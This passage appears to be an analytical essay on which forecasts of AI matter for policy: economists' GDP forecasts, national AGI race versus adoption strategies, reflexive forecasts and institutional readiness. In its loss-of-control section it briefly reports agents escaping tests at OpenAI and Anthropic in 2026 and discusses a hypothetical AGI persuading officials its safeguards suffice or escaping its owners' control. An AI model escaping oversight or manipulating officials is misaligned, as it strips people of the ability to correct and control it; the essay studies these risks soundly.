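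People who work on AI find it hard to believe that the statistics will continue to show so little change. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, compares looking at economic data to watching swimmers in a film when the audience knows a shark is nearby. Clark co-founded Anthropic and sees what the technology can do, but someone can feel certain that the economy must soon change without knowing how long companies will take to reorganise. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect moderate change. They predict that over the next three years AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, while employees at such firms expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

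The most serious objection to the claim that adoption will take decades is that AI, unlike electricity, might help install itself. A capable agent might write the software that connects it to an insurer's old records, draft the new procedures and train the staff. Sarma and colleagues raise this possibility. If agents could do this, the comparison with earlier technologies would no longer hold, because the cost of the complementary changes would fall as AI improved. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers that make careful integration unnecessary. Agents also can't make a legislature meet sooner or persuade patients to trust them.

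Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that adding such obstacles to a model slowed the growth acceleration less than the team had expected. The obstacles were labour frictions, investor uncertainty and underinvestment in research. Epoch AI concludes that people should be confident neither that explosive growth is impossible nor that it is certain. The model is more useful as an argument against certainty than as a forecast. In the model, AI automates more tasks as computing power increases, and with default settings growth reaches 30 percent a year by 2035. But Ege Erdil, who led the work on the model, said he didn't expect American growth to average that much over ten years.

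An estimate of decades therefore seems reasonable for hospitals and courts, but poor for programming. Even if it were right everywhere, it wouldn't follow that no threshold is actionable. A government that needs ten years to reform its universities may have to start when a capability appears, so that it is ready when the effects arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that AI that rapidly improves itself could cause some discontinuities, and they want early warning systems for it. They object that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, which is a good reason to forecast it separately. Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview was also a reasonable response to a specific capability, hacking, and didn't require deciding whether the model was AGI.

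### What the economists expected

Besides the 69 economists, the final sample in the survey by Karger and colleagues had 27 people from the AI industry, 25 from AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants forecast each outcome once taking into account everything they believed, and again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

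In the slow scenario, AI is a helpful assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person up to five days, and AI-run laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. In the rapid scenario, AI researchers do years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The average economist gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

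These are the median forecasts of annual growth in American GDP:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For the earlier period, the economists' medians were 2.0 percent with slow progress and 2.6 percent with moderate progress. In these forecasts, even machines that surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks would therefore add less than a percentage point to growth by the end of the decade. The difference would compound, and by 2050 the American economy would be about $55 trillion in the rapid scenario, 25 percent larger than the $44 trillion in the overall forecast. But growth of 3.5 percent is still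 far below the 30 percent in Epoch AI's model.

The overall forecast is not especially pessimistic, since eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison were lower, at around 2 percent. The survey has weaknesses, though. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team reweighted the responses to correct for this. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues think participants may have kept their forecasts too close to it.

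### Where the disagreement comes from

Tawil, in *The AI Labor Debate*, treats the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption as one core dispute among people who write about jobs. Because Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts under each scenario, they could separate the two. For GDP growth by 2030, their method works like this:

1. Each economist gives a probability of rapid progress, plus a low, a middle and a high forecast of growth, both overall and if progress is rapid. The team turns the forecasts into a range of likely growth rates for each economist in the rapid scenario and works out the range that the same person must expect otherwise.
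2. The team then calculates what would happen if someone picked a scenario at random using the average probabilities, picked an economist, and picked a growth rate from that economist's range. The results would have a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points.
3. The square of the standard deviation is the variance, which the team splits exactly into four parts.

| Source of the variance | Share |
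|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from uncertainty that every economist has. Only 16.4 percent comes from disagreement between economists, and almost all of that is about how a given level of AI would affect growth. Because variance uses squared differences, it somewhat exaggerates the contrast between disagreement about effects and disagreement about scenarios. With disagreement about effects alone, the standard deviation would be about 0.6 percentage points, and with disagreement about scenarios alone it would be about 0.08. The pattern is similar for forecasts of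 labour force participation in 2050, where disagreement about effects makes up 39.7 percent of the variance and disagreement about scenarios 0.2 percent.

The economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because most of them don't think AI will matter much to growth by 2030. The median forecasts imply that rapid progress would raise growth by only about one percentage point, so raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent changes the growth forecast by about 0.13 points.

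The method could have given the opposite answer, as Karger and colleagues show with two hypothetical forecasters who both think rapid AI progress would transform growth. One gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens, while the other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. For this pair, disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about growth within scenarios accounts for about 3 percent.

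Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion based on published forecasts: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." The forecasts he collected vary widely. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh gives growth of about 18 percent a year if AI can do everything within 20 years.

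Acemoglu's calculation illustrates Cunningham's point. Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks and assumed that automating 23 percent of those would be profitable within ten years, which comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks. With savings of 27 percent on labour costs, and allowing for costs other than labour, productivity rises by 0.71 percent over the decade. If the only change were that AI could profitably take over 40 percent of all tasks, the same formula would give about 6 percent. The International Monetary Fund used almost the same 20, 23 and 27 percent figures for Europe. According to ProMarket, a working paper by Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron similarly criticises economists' models for concentrating on what AI can do now and neglecting how fast it spreads and how much of a job it could eventually do.

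Both conclusions may be right about the people they describe. Cunningham compared forecasts that assume anything from modest tools to full automation, while Karger and colleagues surveyed people whose views were mostly much closer together. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may not represent the most extreme views in the AI industry. A respondent who expects AI far beyond the rapid scenario can express that belief only in the economic forecast, where the calculation counts it as disagreement about AI's effects.

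Karger and colleagues discuss a similar problem with ambiguous scenarios. Each scenario combines research, creative work and robotics, so one economist who imagines rapid progress might expect excellent software and clumsy robots, while another expects both to be excellent. The written explanations suggest that most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower robotics, so the team thinks the effect is limited.

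The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because participants gave full ranges only for rapid progress and overall. It therefore counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement within a scenario. The economists' medians for those two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, and a rough calculation suggests that this accounts for about 2 of the 16.1 percentage points. Counting those 2 points as disagreement about AI progress would make that disagreement several times larger, but still much smaller than disagreement about AI's effects.

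The calculation covers growth, participation, unemployment, household income and wealth inequality, so it doesn't show where people disagree about catastrophic risk. Someone could expect 2.5 percent growth until 2030 and a one-in-ten chance that AI takes over in 2031, and their growth forecast would look ordinary. For that person, the date of a dangerous capability could be the most important number. Some participants who forecast high growth doubted that GDP would still be a relevant measure in a radically changed world, and Karger and colleagues mention predictions that the United States might no longer exist.

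### Losing control before growth accelerates

Daniel Kokotajlo made a broader case against economic targets in 2020, several years before *AI 2027*. His *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that planners should care most about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come long before any visible disaster, for example when a company deploys a system that nobody can later remove.

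Faster growth and the point of no return may depend on different AI capabilities and follow them after different delays. Speeding up the world economy requires AI that is cheaper than people at a great many jobs, and probably new factories and robots, while gaining political influence might require only one very clever system. Kokotajlo imagines an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, far too much to replace many workers. It could still persuade a government that its safeguards were sufficient and its critics paranoid, especially if many respected people already thought so, and growth might not pick up until years later.

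Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output was still growing at roughly its old pace. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and global growth didn't accelerate much until around 1850. Many of the people Europeans conquered had passed the point of no return before that acceleration. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and the conquests also took more than two centuries, much longer than the delay he worries about with AI.

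One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so growth should accelerate at least a little first. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable acceleration might require automating about 30 percent of human tasks, and that by then AI could probably do what one of the catastrophic routes requires. Epoch AI's model weakens this reply, because in some versions growth exceeds 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. If that is anywhere near right, automating a smaller share would already show up in the statistics. But Kokotajlo claims only that GDP is loosely connected to the point of no return, which could come before the acceleration, during it or years afterwards. His list of scenarios supports that claim, but doesn't show that the scenarios where it comes early are likely.

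Kokotajlo agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's "AGI is not a milestone" that GDP would respond late to a new capability. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reassuring because they think dangerous effects also require people to give AI access and authority. They distinguish *capability*, what an AI can do, from *power*, what its surroundings let it change, and they expect commercial incentives and regulation to keep humans in charge. Kokotajlo worries that an AI could gain power by persuading a few officials, without millions of firms adopting it. The agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 caused harm without being widely adopted, though the harm fell far short of taking over a government.

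### Retraining, tax and schools

Adoption and economic forecasts are most useful for decisions about the economy itself. A labour ministry planning retraining needs to know which jobs AI will do and how intensively. It should be careful about relying on the unemployment rate. Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2050, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, but expected labour force participation to fall to 55 percent, compared with 59.2 percent if progress is slow. The difference in participation is about 11 million people at today's population, and a ministry watching only unemployment could miss most of them.

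For a treasury, the important forecast target is the share of national income that goes to workers. The economists expected it to fall from about 55.5 percent in 2025 to 50 percent by 2050, or to 45 percent with rapid progress. The AI experts' median for the rapid case was 40 percent. At 45 percent, the payroll tax base would be almost a fifth smaller relative to the economy than in 2025. A treasury could use these figures when considering whether to tax more capital income, but the year AGI arrives would be of very little use for estimating how much revenue to replace.

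An education ministry has to look further ahead, because today's ten-year-olds will still be working in the 2070s. The economists expected care and service jobs to grow from about 46 percent of the labour force to 52.5 percent by 2050, or to 57.1 percent with rapid progress. Training more carers and nurses therefore makes sense under either forecast. The outlook for office and analytical work is less certain, because the economists expected its share to stay at 20 to 22 percent, while superforecasters thought rapid progress would reduce it to 16 percent.

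Even a good economic forecast doesn't determine policy. A job guarantee had the support of 57.1 percent of the public but only 13.7 percent of economists, although the two groups' overall forecasts were similar. Both groups preferred retraining, which 71.8 percent of economists supported. Economists expected a programme paying up to $25,000 a year for two years to raise labour force participation by half a percentage point by 2030, or by a full point if AI progressed rapidly, though several doubted that workers could retrain fast enough to keep up in that case.

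These targets are also less useful for harms that happen faster or require fewer users. A retraining programme can start small and expand as surveys show AI doing more of the work in particular occupations, provided the ministry begins before people lose their jobs. A biosecurity agency can't do the same, because one person with the right model could cause the harm while the share of businesses using AI stayed at 25 percent. Kokotajlo's argument implies that by the time GDP accelerates, it could be too late to do anything about a loss of control.

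## National strategy: leading in AGI or leading in adoption

Governments face the same choice of targets when they compare themselves with rival countries. Some strategists think the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting lead. If they are right, a government should forecast when AGI will arrive and how far behind the runner-up will be. Others think a country gains more from using a new technology throughout its economy than from inventing it. In that case, the government should forecast skills and adoption, and it matters much less if a rival's best laboratory is a few months ahead.

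### Why the first country might keep its lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote a short version of the case for racing before they attack it: superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, China is still in contention, and the survival of the free world is at stake. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. AGI can do AI research, so progress speeds up sharply once it exists.
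2. The leader pulls so far ahead that a rival a few months behind can't catch up.
3. The leader turns this into military or economic dominance before the rival can copy its AI, steal it or attack.
4. The leader keeps control of its own AI.

More than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite this result in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

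An acceleration of that size would change how much a short lead matters. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a country six months ahead leads by about seven points. If the leader automates its research and progresses ten times faster, and the follower does the same six months later, the leader gains 70 points in those six months, which is five years of progress at the old pace. If automation only doubles the pace, the leader gains 14 points, or one year of progress at the old pace. A forecast of the gap in months is therefore of little use without a forecast of how much automation speeds up research.

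*Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* uses recent data to argue against the idea of a durable lead. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 compared with China's $9.3 billion, yet Chinese models stayed close behind. This is good evidence that money and chips haven't produced a lasting lead so far. It is much weaker evidence about a period when AI does the research, because the country with more chips could then run more AI researchers.

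Dominance over other countries is harder to achieve than a high benchmark score. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could make it safe to attack a nuclear power. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every nuclear weapon at the first attempt, without having tested the plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random or keep its command systems off the network. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for only four years and didn't turn it into permanent control of world politics. Fearon is more worried that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

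Rendall and colleagues focus on whether the winner would stay in control. A state with superintelligence might rule all the others, but if the superintelligence escaped its control, the AI would rule instead. Racing makes this loss of control more likely because it gives each side a reason to skimp on safety. So someone can accept the first three premises and still think racing is a terrible idea.

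### Ding's case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied past industrial revolutions for lessons about AI. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the evidence from all his cases pointed away from the standard account, in which the country that first masters a disruptive technology dominates the new industry and rises to the top. An IMF review of his book (2024) calls this account the leading sectors theory, which historians such as Paul Kennedy made popular.

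Ding's main case is Britain. He told ChinaTalk that Britain industrialised faster than France or the Netherlands because iron machine-making and mechanisation gradually spread through its whole economy. The usual account instead emphasises cotton textiles, the fast-growing new industry of the time. He makes a similar argument about the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the strongest economy because it had a broad supply of mechanical engineers who could bring machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another. Japan never overtook the United States, as many people in the 1980s expected it to through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors, and American firms made wider use of computers.

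If a new technology doubles productivity in an industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy, total output rises by 2 percent. If it raises productivity by only 10 percent but across 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 6 percent. Technologies of the second sort, such as electricity, are called *general-purpose technologies*. They take decades to spread, so a head start of a year or two in inventing one hardly matters, but differences in how fast countries adopt it add up.

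Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the same idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021), using electricity as their case. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect many military activities, but only after a delay, and to favour forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

In the Asia Experts Forum interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding recommends more ways to learn AI engineering, such as community colleges and skill certificates. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to build these skills. He also said in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) that China was still very much a fast follower in AI. Ding can therefore be relaxed about both a Chinese laboratory getting ahead for a few months and China's long-run chances, which worry people who believe in a race.

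Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and a historian who knows who won can usually find something the winner did more widely. But the strongest objection is that AI might improve itself, which none of the earlier technologies could do. AI might also speed up its own adoption. Even if offices and hospitals adopted it as slowly as ever, the leader might not need widespread adoption, because Ding's mechanism takes decades and the leader in the example above gained five years of progress in six months.

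The strength of the objection depends on how fast AI self-improvement is. Sarma and colleagues describe a view in which limited chips and data, along with diminishing returns, slow progress so much that a decade or more separates fully automated research from superintelligence. Adoption would then still have time to shape national strength, as Ding's theory predicts. Both theories could also be right in sequence, with adoption determining national strength until AI can run its own research and the size of a country's AI lead determining it afterwards. A planner who thinks so needs adoption forecasts now, and also a forecast of when AI will be able to run its own research, to know when to stop relying on the adoption forecasts.

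| | First-mover theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| What to forecast | Date of AGI, gap between leaders, speed-up from automated research | AI engineering skills, breadth and intensity of adoption |
| What to fund | Large training runs, security for model weights | Training courses, help for smaller firms |
| What would undermine it | Rivals catch up even after research is automated | AI improves and installs itself |

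### American and Chinese targets

The plainest official statement of the first-mover theory came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. In February 2025 the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is misdirecting policy. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models can be released for general use, and company heads decide whether to release them. The comparison is also a poor guide for a government that wants AI's economic benefits, which depend on that release.

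The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race, but it argues for winning on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI *ecosystem* will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. A country can have the largest ecosystem without reaching AGI first. The plan's measures include retraining workers, encouraging open-weight models, and getting businesses, federal agencies and the Department of Defense to use AI. Several of these measures fit Ding's emphasis on adoption.

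American policy has kept this mixture. President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and on 29 September 2026 he ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* announces a race for super intelligence, but most of its programmes promote the use of AI, through AI lessons for schoolchildren, a national competition for students and teachers, and exports of American chips and models to allies. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the new body has no budget or legal authority. By contrast, Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads and which uses AI to speed up research in 278 projects. The mission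 is a large programme for adopting AI in science rather than a state project to build AGI, which remains the business of private companies.

China's cabinet, the State Council, set official targets for adoption in its AI Plus plan, published in August 2025. The plan aims for a take-up rate above 70 percent for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and above 90 percent by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan is close to what Ding recommends, but it doesn't explain how to calculate the rate. If every new phone with an AI assistant counts, China could pass 70 percent while people use AI for very little of their work. Comparing that figure with the roughly one in four American businesses that report using AI therefore wouldn't show that China is far ahead.

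Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese developers to both Beijing's priorities and the developers' constraints. A chip shortage makes a race to the largest model unattractive, so the emphasis on adoption may not show what China would do with more chips. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. But China is also pursuing frontier AI. DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as the company's goal, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has a chapter on China's effort to control every layer of AI "from wafer to weights". Domestic chips would help with both adoption and frontier development.

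A House Homeland Security Committee report (November 2026) found that American firms already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. The committee considers this a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China, and compares it to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable and worked, and removing it cost billions. An American firm that runs a Chinese model raises the American adoption rate, which is a gain for the United States under Ding's theory but a weakness in the committee's view. A government that cares about dependence therefore has to track whose models its firms use, which the committee found hard to do.

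A government can try to lead in both AGI and adoption until the two aims compete for the same resources. Chips in a giant training run can't serve hospitals at the same time, and a model that the state keeps secret for military reasons can't raise productivity in insurance. When the aims conflict, officials have to decide whether they believe national advantage depends more on building AGI first or on adopting AI widely.

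### The Two Moonshots exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise in which players face this kind of decision. In a related RAND exercise, players act as senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to the president. In Two Moonshots, players first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a crash programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for direct government support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims is AGI.

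Players had to judge whether either claim was credible, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims for itself. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and some ideas went further, such as giving companies access to classified data. Players also debated what the United States would lose if China crossed the threshold first. The longer they expected the first mover's advantage to last, the more seriously they considered steps that would help American developers but risk a crisis with China.

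The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. After a company announces AGI, the government may have only weeks or months if the term means a system that can take over AI research, but years if it means a system that has transformed the economy. Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its normal procedures.

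Players' main worries mattered as well as the definition. Given the same scenario, with the same 12 months in it, those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried most about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

These exercises help show how people reason, but they can't measure how much the definition matters. Girven, who works on the programme, writes that its aim is "not prediction but preparedness". He counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run. If Two Moonshots was typical, around 80 people played it. Nobody assigned them definitions at random, so someone who already wanted a tough response to China may for that reason have chosen a definition of AGI that made the matter urgent. The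 scenario also encouraged players to think in terms of a race by mentioning a deadline and a Chinese programme in its opening lines, and players knew that a bad decision couldn't lead to a real war.

RAND could run a better test with little effort by giving half of the groups a definition based on automated research and the other half one based on economic effects, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the recommendations. Until someone does this, Two Moonshots supports the modest conclusion that experienced people can hear the same news and disagree about what to do partly because they mean different things by AGI.

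### When a forecast becomes a schedule

Forecasts can also change what they predict. The best-documented example comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a future co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised this to every two years. The industry's trade association came to use this trend as the baseline for a shared roadmap. A chip factory needs new machines, materials and design software at the same time, and each comes from a different supplier. The agreed schedule let every supplier invest in the next generation knowing that the others were doing the same. Firms also expected to fall behind their competitors if they planned for slower progress. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as saying that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

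The roadmap depended on physics allowing transistors to keep shrinking, which it did for decades. When shrinking them became much harder and more expensive, setting a target date was no longer enough. The industry ended the roadmap in its old form in 2016. A forecast that everyone adopts can coordinate effort and perhaps bring a result forward, but it can't remove a technical obstacle.

OpenAI's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 resembles an entry on such a roadmap. The company can direct chips and staff towards that goal. Competitors who believe in a first-mover advantage may bring their own plans forward in case OpenAI succeeds, and chip makers and power companies may build for that date too. But the semiconductor roadmap coordinated many firms that depended on each other. OpenAI's rivals don't need OpenAI to succeed, so a date that only OpenAI has chosen can make them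 hurry without helping them work together.

Forecasters should be careful with a date like this. It is evidence about what OpenAI will attempt and, since the company knows its own unreleased systems, some evidence about what it can do. But if outside forecasters move their dates towards 2028 because of the announcement, and OpenAI's staff are then reassured by those forecasts, the agreement is partly circular. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies may share errors because they belong to the same social circles.

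Reflexive forecasts, which influence the outcome they predict, are also hard to score. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2036 without a published forecast, but a forecast of 2030 attracts enough investment to bring it forward to 2033. The forecast is wrong by three years, but would have been wrong by six if it had not influenced investment. Now suppose AGI would have arrived in 2030, but the forecast alarmed governments into slowing development until 2033. The forecast is again wrong by three years, this time because governments acted on it.

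### Do short dates feed a race?

Critics of short AGI timelines think the investment response is the stronger one. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence (2025)* cites Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project that Trump endorsed, as an example of how expectations of AGI and fear of falling behind lead to construction. *High vs. Low AGI (2025)* describes a loop in which treating AGI as a struggle for survival leads to secrecy and distrust, which then seem to confirm that view. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. If they think a rival is about to gain the power to disarm them, they may attack first, even if AGI could never provide that power.

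People who publish short timelines reply that the dates also prompt safety work, and they have some evidence. Many researchers and donors moved into AI safety because they expected AGI soon, and *AI 2027* uses its forecasts to argue for slowing down. Companies have also responded, though so far with few binding commitments. Stan reports that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord with Trump that has no penalties or timetable. That is a weak response compared with $500 billion of data centres, but the comparison exaggerates the harm that forecasts do, because companies would build many of those data centres anyway to serve paying customers.

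Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one, because the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when each country is guessing what the other has. Miles Brundage disagrees, because companies under pressure already cut corners on safety. His position seems stronger. Kreps's argument requires the race to be open as well as fast, and countries that think the winner takes everything have strong reasons to hide their progress.

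The model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) helps show when a forecast pushes countries towards a race. In its simplest version, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes things worse. Adding a shared risk of catastrophe can make cooperation possible. The table uses invented numbers to show why. In its last two columns, any sabotage exposes both countries to an expected loss of 2.

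| One country's result | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages | Rival cooperates, with shared risk | Rival sabotages, with shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| It sabotages | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without the shared risk, sabotage is the better choice whatever the rival does. With it, a country should cooperate if it expects its rival to cooperate, since its payoff is then 3 rather than 2, but it should still choose sabotage if it expects sabotage. Cooperation therefore requires each side to believe in the danger and to believe that the other side does too.

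In such a model, the effect of an early AGI date depends on the players' other beliefs. It makes prompt sabotage or a crash programme more attractive to those who believe the winner gains a lasting lead, and an agreement more urgent to those who believe nobody can yet control such a system. The players in Two Moonshots split in much this way. Forecasters who worry about speeding up a race would probably do little good by withholding their dates, because the leading companies have better information and would carry on, while legislators and the public would know less. They could do more by publishing, next to the date, how long they expect a lead to last and how likely they think the winner is to lose control of the system.

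## Institutional readiness

An institution is ready for an AI capability if its *response time* is shorter than its *warning time*. Warning time runs from the first credible sign of the capability to the start of the harm, and response time runs from the same sign until a defence works. A country can lead the world in AI research and adoption and still have institutions that respond too slowly, such as hospitals that need five years to replace their software.

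Response time is easy to underestimate because it includes noticing the sign, deciding what to do, and finding money and staff, as well as doing the work. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments of AI will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. An agency that assesses AI once a year will notice a new capability six months late on average.

An institution can be ready for one AI capability but not for another. A bank can warn its staff about AI-written phishing emails within a week, but it may need years to replace the encryption in its cash machines. Readiness therefore differs from general state capacity. A government may run good schools and collect taxes efficiently without employing anyone who can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Nor does a national AI strategy make a country ready if nobody has the money or legal power to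 act on it at short notice.

### What the national indices measure

The best-known indices measure something broader than institutional readiness. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores 174 countries from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. On 2023 data, Singapore came first with 0.80, followed by Denmark with 0.78 and the United States with 0.77. The index is useful for judging whether a country can benefit from AI, since schooling and internet access help people use AI and find new jobs.

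Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, assesses how well placed governments are to use AI in public services. Its 2024 index ranked the United States first of 188 countries, with 87 points out of 100, and Singapore second with 84. Publishing a national AI strategy raised a country's score. Oxford Insights redesigned the index in 2025 and made resilience one of its six pillars, which brings the index closer to measuring readiness in the sense used here.

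But neither index compares how long a country would take to respond with how much warning it would have. Singapore's 0.80 would be the same whether its hospitals needed six months or six years to replace vulnerable systems. A country with a high score can even be more exposed, because putting all its public services online gives attackers more to break.

Covid-19 provided a rough test of readiness scores. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second for pandemic preparedness, but both then had more deaths per head than many countries ranked far below them. Later analyses that adjusted for age and uncounted deaths found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, though the United States remained a clear exception.

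Timing an actual response would measure readiness more directly. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes alliance told company boards that "it is not enough to have controls" and that leaders must also be confident the controls would work in a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. An auditor could test a hospital's controls by disconnecting its main records system without notice and recording how long the staff took to get the backup running.

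### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have a formula for this comparison. Most websites, banks and messaging services rely on public-key cryptography, whose security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, so organisations are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different problems. Switching only once such a computer exists would be too late, because attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

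Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that data with a long life needs an earlier switch. The rule that bears Mosca's name compares three periods:

- *x*, the number of years the data must stay secret
- *y*, the number of years it takes to change the systems
- *z*, the number of years until someone can break the code

An organisation's messages must stay secret for *x* years, replacing its code will take *y* years, and attackers will be able to break the old code in *z* years. If *x* + *y* > *z*, the organisation is already late, because the last message under the old code goes out in year *y* and has to stay secret until year *x* + *y*, after attackers have become able to read it.

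These invented organisations all start at the end of 2026. The last two columns show how many years each has to spare, with a minus sign if it is late.

| Organisation and data | *x* | *y* | *x* + *y* | To spare if *z* = 9 | To spare if *z* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, payment approvals | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Insurer, claims | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 | −4 |
| Hospital, patient records | 20 | 5 | 25 | −16 | −21 |

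Even if the hospital could change its systems overnight, it would be too late to protect the records it sent yesterday, because they must stay secret for 20 years and the code used to encrypt them will last at most nine. It should still hurry, because finishing in one year instead of five would keep four years of records from attackers.

Since nobody knows *z*, the inequality gives a probability of being late. In 2015, Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption scheme, by 2026 and a one-in-two chance by 2031. An organisation whose *x* and *y* added up to 11 years therefore had a one-in-seven chance of already being late, and one whose total was 16 years had a one-in-two chance.

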